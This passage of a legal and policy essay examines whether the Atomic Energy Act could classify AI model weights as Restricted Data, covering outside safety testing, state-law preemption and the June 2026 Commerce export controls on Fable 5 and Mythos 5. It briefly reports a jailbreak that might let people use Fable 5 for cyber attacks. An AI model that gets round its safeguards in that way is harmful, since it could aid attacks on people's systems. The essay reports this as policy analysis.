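Companies now rely on many outsiders to test their models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5 before its release. If the weights had contained Restricted Data, the private testers would have required clearances and a need to know, and the British testers would have required an agreement between the two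 governments. NNSA's experts could take over the nuclear questions. But the outsiders also test for hacking, biological weapons and deception, and they would lose access for that work too, even if the only Restricted Data in the weights were one detail about enrichment.

People could still sue the company, but the courts would be less useful to them. A federal judge can read classified evidence, but someone suing over an unrelated harm would struggle to obtain the model or its records, and the government could intervene to keep them secret.

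Journalists would have trouble checking official claims about the model. According to Cliffipedia, Aryeh Neier, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union, warned in a 1980 essay that the government could use the born-secret doctrine to suppress reporting on nuclear accidents and contamination. Part 1045's ban on classifying purely health, safety or environmental information addresses much of his concern about accidents, but it would not help a reporter find out whether a company ignored its own test results, because those results would describe what the model could disclose.

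### The case for classifying it anyway

The best reason to accept these losses is that a disclosure from a model may be impossible to undo. Zhang and Henderson write that if a developer openly releases the weights of a model with Restricted Data in it, "you can't take it back". A delay of some months while officials examine a closed model costs the company money, but the company can still release the model afterwards.

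Classification under the Act also has more rules than most of the alternatives. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must sign the determination, and DOE must publish a notice and may not act to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954) lists keeping Congress "currently informed" among its purposes, and section 303 requires DOE to keep the responsible committees informed of its activities. Members of those committees can hear the classified reasons, but the company's competitors and the press cannot. None of these protections would apply to a private request that a company withdraw a model.

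However, committee oversight depends on DOE reporting fully, and a committee cannot test a model itself. Members who thought the Secretary was wrong also could not tell the public. They could hold up funding or change the law, but both remedies are slow, and the company would be losing customers every day.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises a question under the Act, and to tell developers how to test for them. They argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller developers that will reach the same capabilities later. The proposal is sensible, although the thresholds could not be very precise without revealing the information they protect. NNSA's indicators for Anthropic's classifier suggest that officials can write useful guidance that companies are allowed to see.

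### Whether the Act overrides state AI laws

Zhang and Henderson also think the Act may override state laws on the nuclear risks of AI. They reason that it has no savings clause, a provision that preserves other laws, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over nuclear information. Under this doctrine, called field preemption, states cannot add rules on a subject Congress has taken over, even rules that agree with the federal ones. Zhang and Henderson give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped to create. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

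The claim about savings clauses is wrong. The Act has at least three provisions of this kind.

- Section 274(k) leaves states free to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".
- Section 146(a) provides that the Act's main sections on controlling information do not exclude "the applicable provisions of any other laws".
- Section 231, in U.S. Code's *Applicability of other laws* (2018), provides the same for the offences involving Restricted Data.

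Their conclusion could still be right, because none of these clearly protects a state law on nuclear information. Section 274(k) limits only the effect of section 274, which deals with how states share in regulating radioactive materials. The other two are closer to the subject, but "any other laws" may mean only federal laws such as the Espionage Act. Section 146(a) also bars any "Government agency" from using those laws inconsistently with the Act, and the Act defines a government agency as a federal one. If Congress had been thinking of state laws, it would probably have restricted state agencies too.

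The Supreme Court's cases help the states more. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), California had banned new nuclear plants until the country had a way to dispose of their waste. The Court said the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it upheld the ban because California's reason was economic. A year later, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court let a jury award punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, although the state could not have regulated the plant's safety. SB 1047 would have imposed liability after a disaster, so *Silkwood* is a good precedent for the provision that Zhang and Henderson thought was at risk.

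In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court voted six to three to uphold Virginia's ban on uranium mining. The Act regulates uranium after it leaves the ground, and the majority would not extend it to mining on private land. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, also refused to consider whether Virginia's real motive was fear of radiation. A state could similarly argue that the Act regulates who may communicate Restricted Data, not how a company assesses the risks of its software.

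But all three cases were about plants and materials. The federal government has a stronger claim to control nuclear secrets, because only its officials can decide what is Restricted Data and only the Attorney General can prosecute under the Act. A state law that listed the nuclear facts a model must not disclose, or that banned models containing Restricted Data, would probably fail. The state would be making decisions that Congress gave to DOE, and it would have to learn the secrets to make them.

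California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is much safer. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help in making a nuclear weapon, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The act does not decide what information is secret, and it lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a company could obey both state and federal law.

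A determination would reduce the state's role in practice even if the law survived. The company could report that an incident happened but not what the model disclosed. The emergency office could not check the report without cleared staff and DOE's agreement. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, could hardly seek them for an omission that federal law required.

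### The June 2026 cut-off

The government has shown that it prefers to require licences when it is worried about a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to disable both models. The letter, which Bloomberg reporters saw, threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

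*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials had heard from Amazon about a jailbreak that might let people use Fable 5 for cyber attacks. Anthropic replied that the technique found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On June 26 Commerce let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), Commerce had lifted the controls by July 1 but still had not explained them.

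The simplest reason Washington did not use the Atomic Energy Act is that the danger was hacking. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the models' capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*. But the Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy, so this comparison does not make a software flaw Restricted Data.

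The government would have had reason to prefer export controls even if its concern had been nuclear. The Commerce Department could impose them by letter, without public notice or a finding of "undue risk" signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, and could then relax them customer by customer. Classification is harder to adjust because it applies to information, not to a product. Greenberg Traurig notes that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Because an export licence depends on who the user is, Commerce was able to let some users back onto Mythos 5 while Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. If the underlying weights had contained Restricted Data, both versions would have had the same status and every user would have needed a clearance.

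Commerce's legal position was not obviously stronger than DOE's would have been. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that Commerce relied in its letter on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power over remote access that it assumed it had in the letter. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". DOE's procedure for private information at least has a published test and a named decision-maker.

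The government would have more reason to use the Atomic Energy Act against a developer that was about to publish its weights. Export rules generally exempt software that is already published, and they do not stop Americans from sharing it with each other inside the country. The Act has neither limit, and an injunction can prevent a release. A signed determination would be most useful in the weeks before an open release, and much less useful once people had downloaded the weights.

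No DOE or White House statement, bill or order from 2026 appears to address whether a private AI model can be Restricted Data. From fiscal year 2026, a provision in the U.S. Code limits NNSA's AI funding to its nuclear security missions. Testing commercial models for weapons knowledge would fit that description fairly easily, but the provision gives NNSA no authority over the companies. DOE's publicity has concentrated on the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. DOE's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) credits the programme with securing billions of dollars in public-private partnerships. Because DOE depends on AI companies as partners, it may be slow to classify one of their products.
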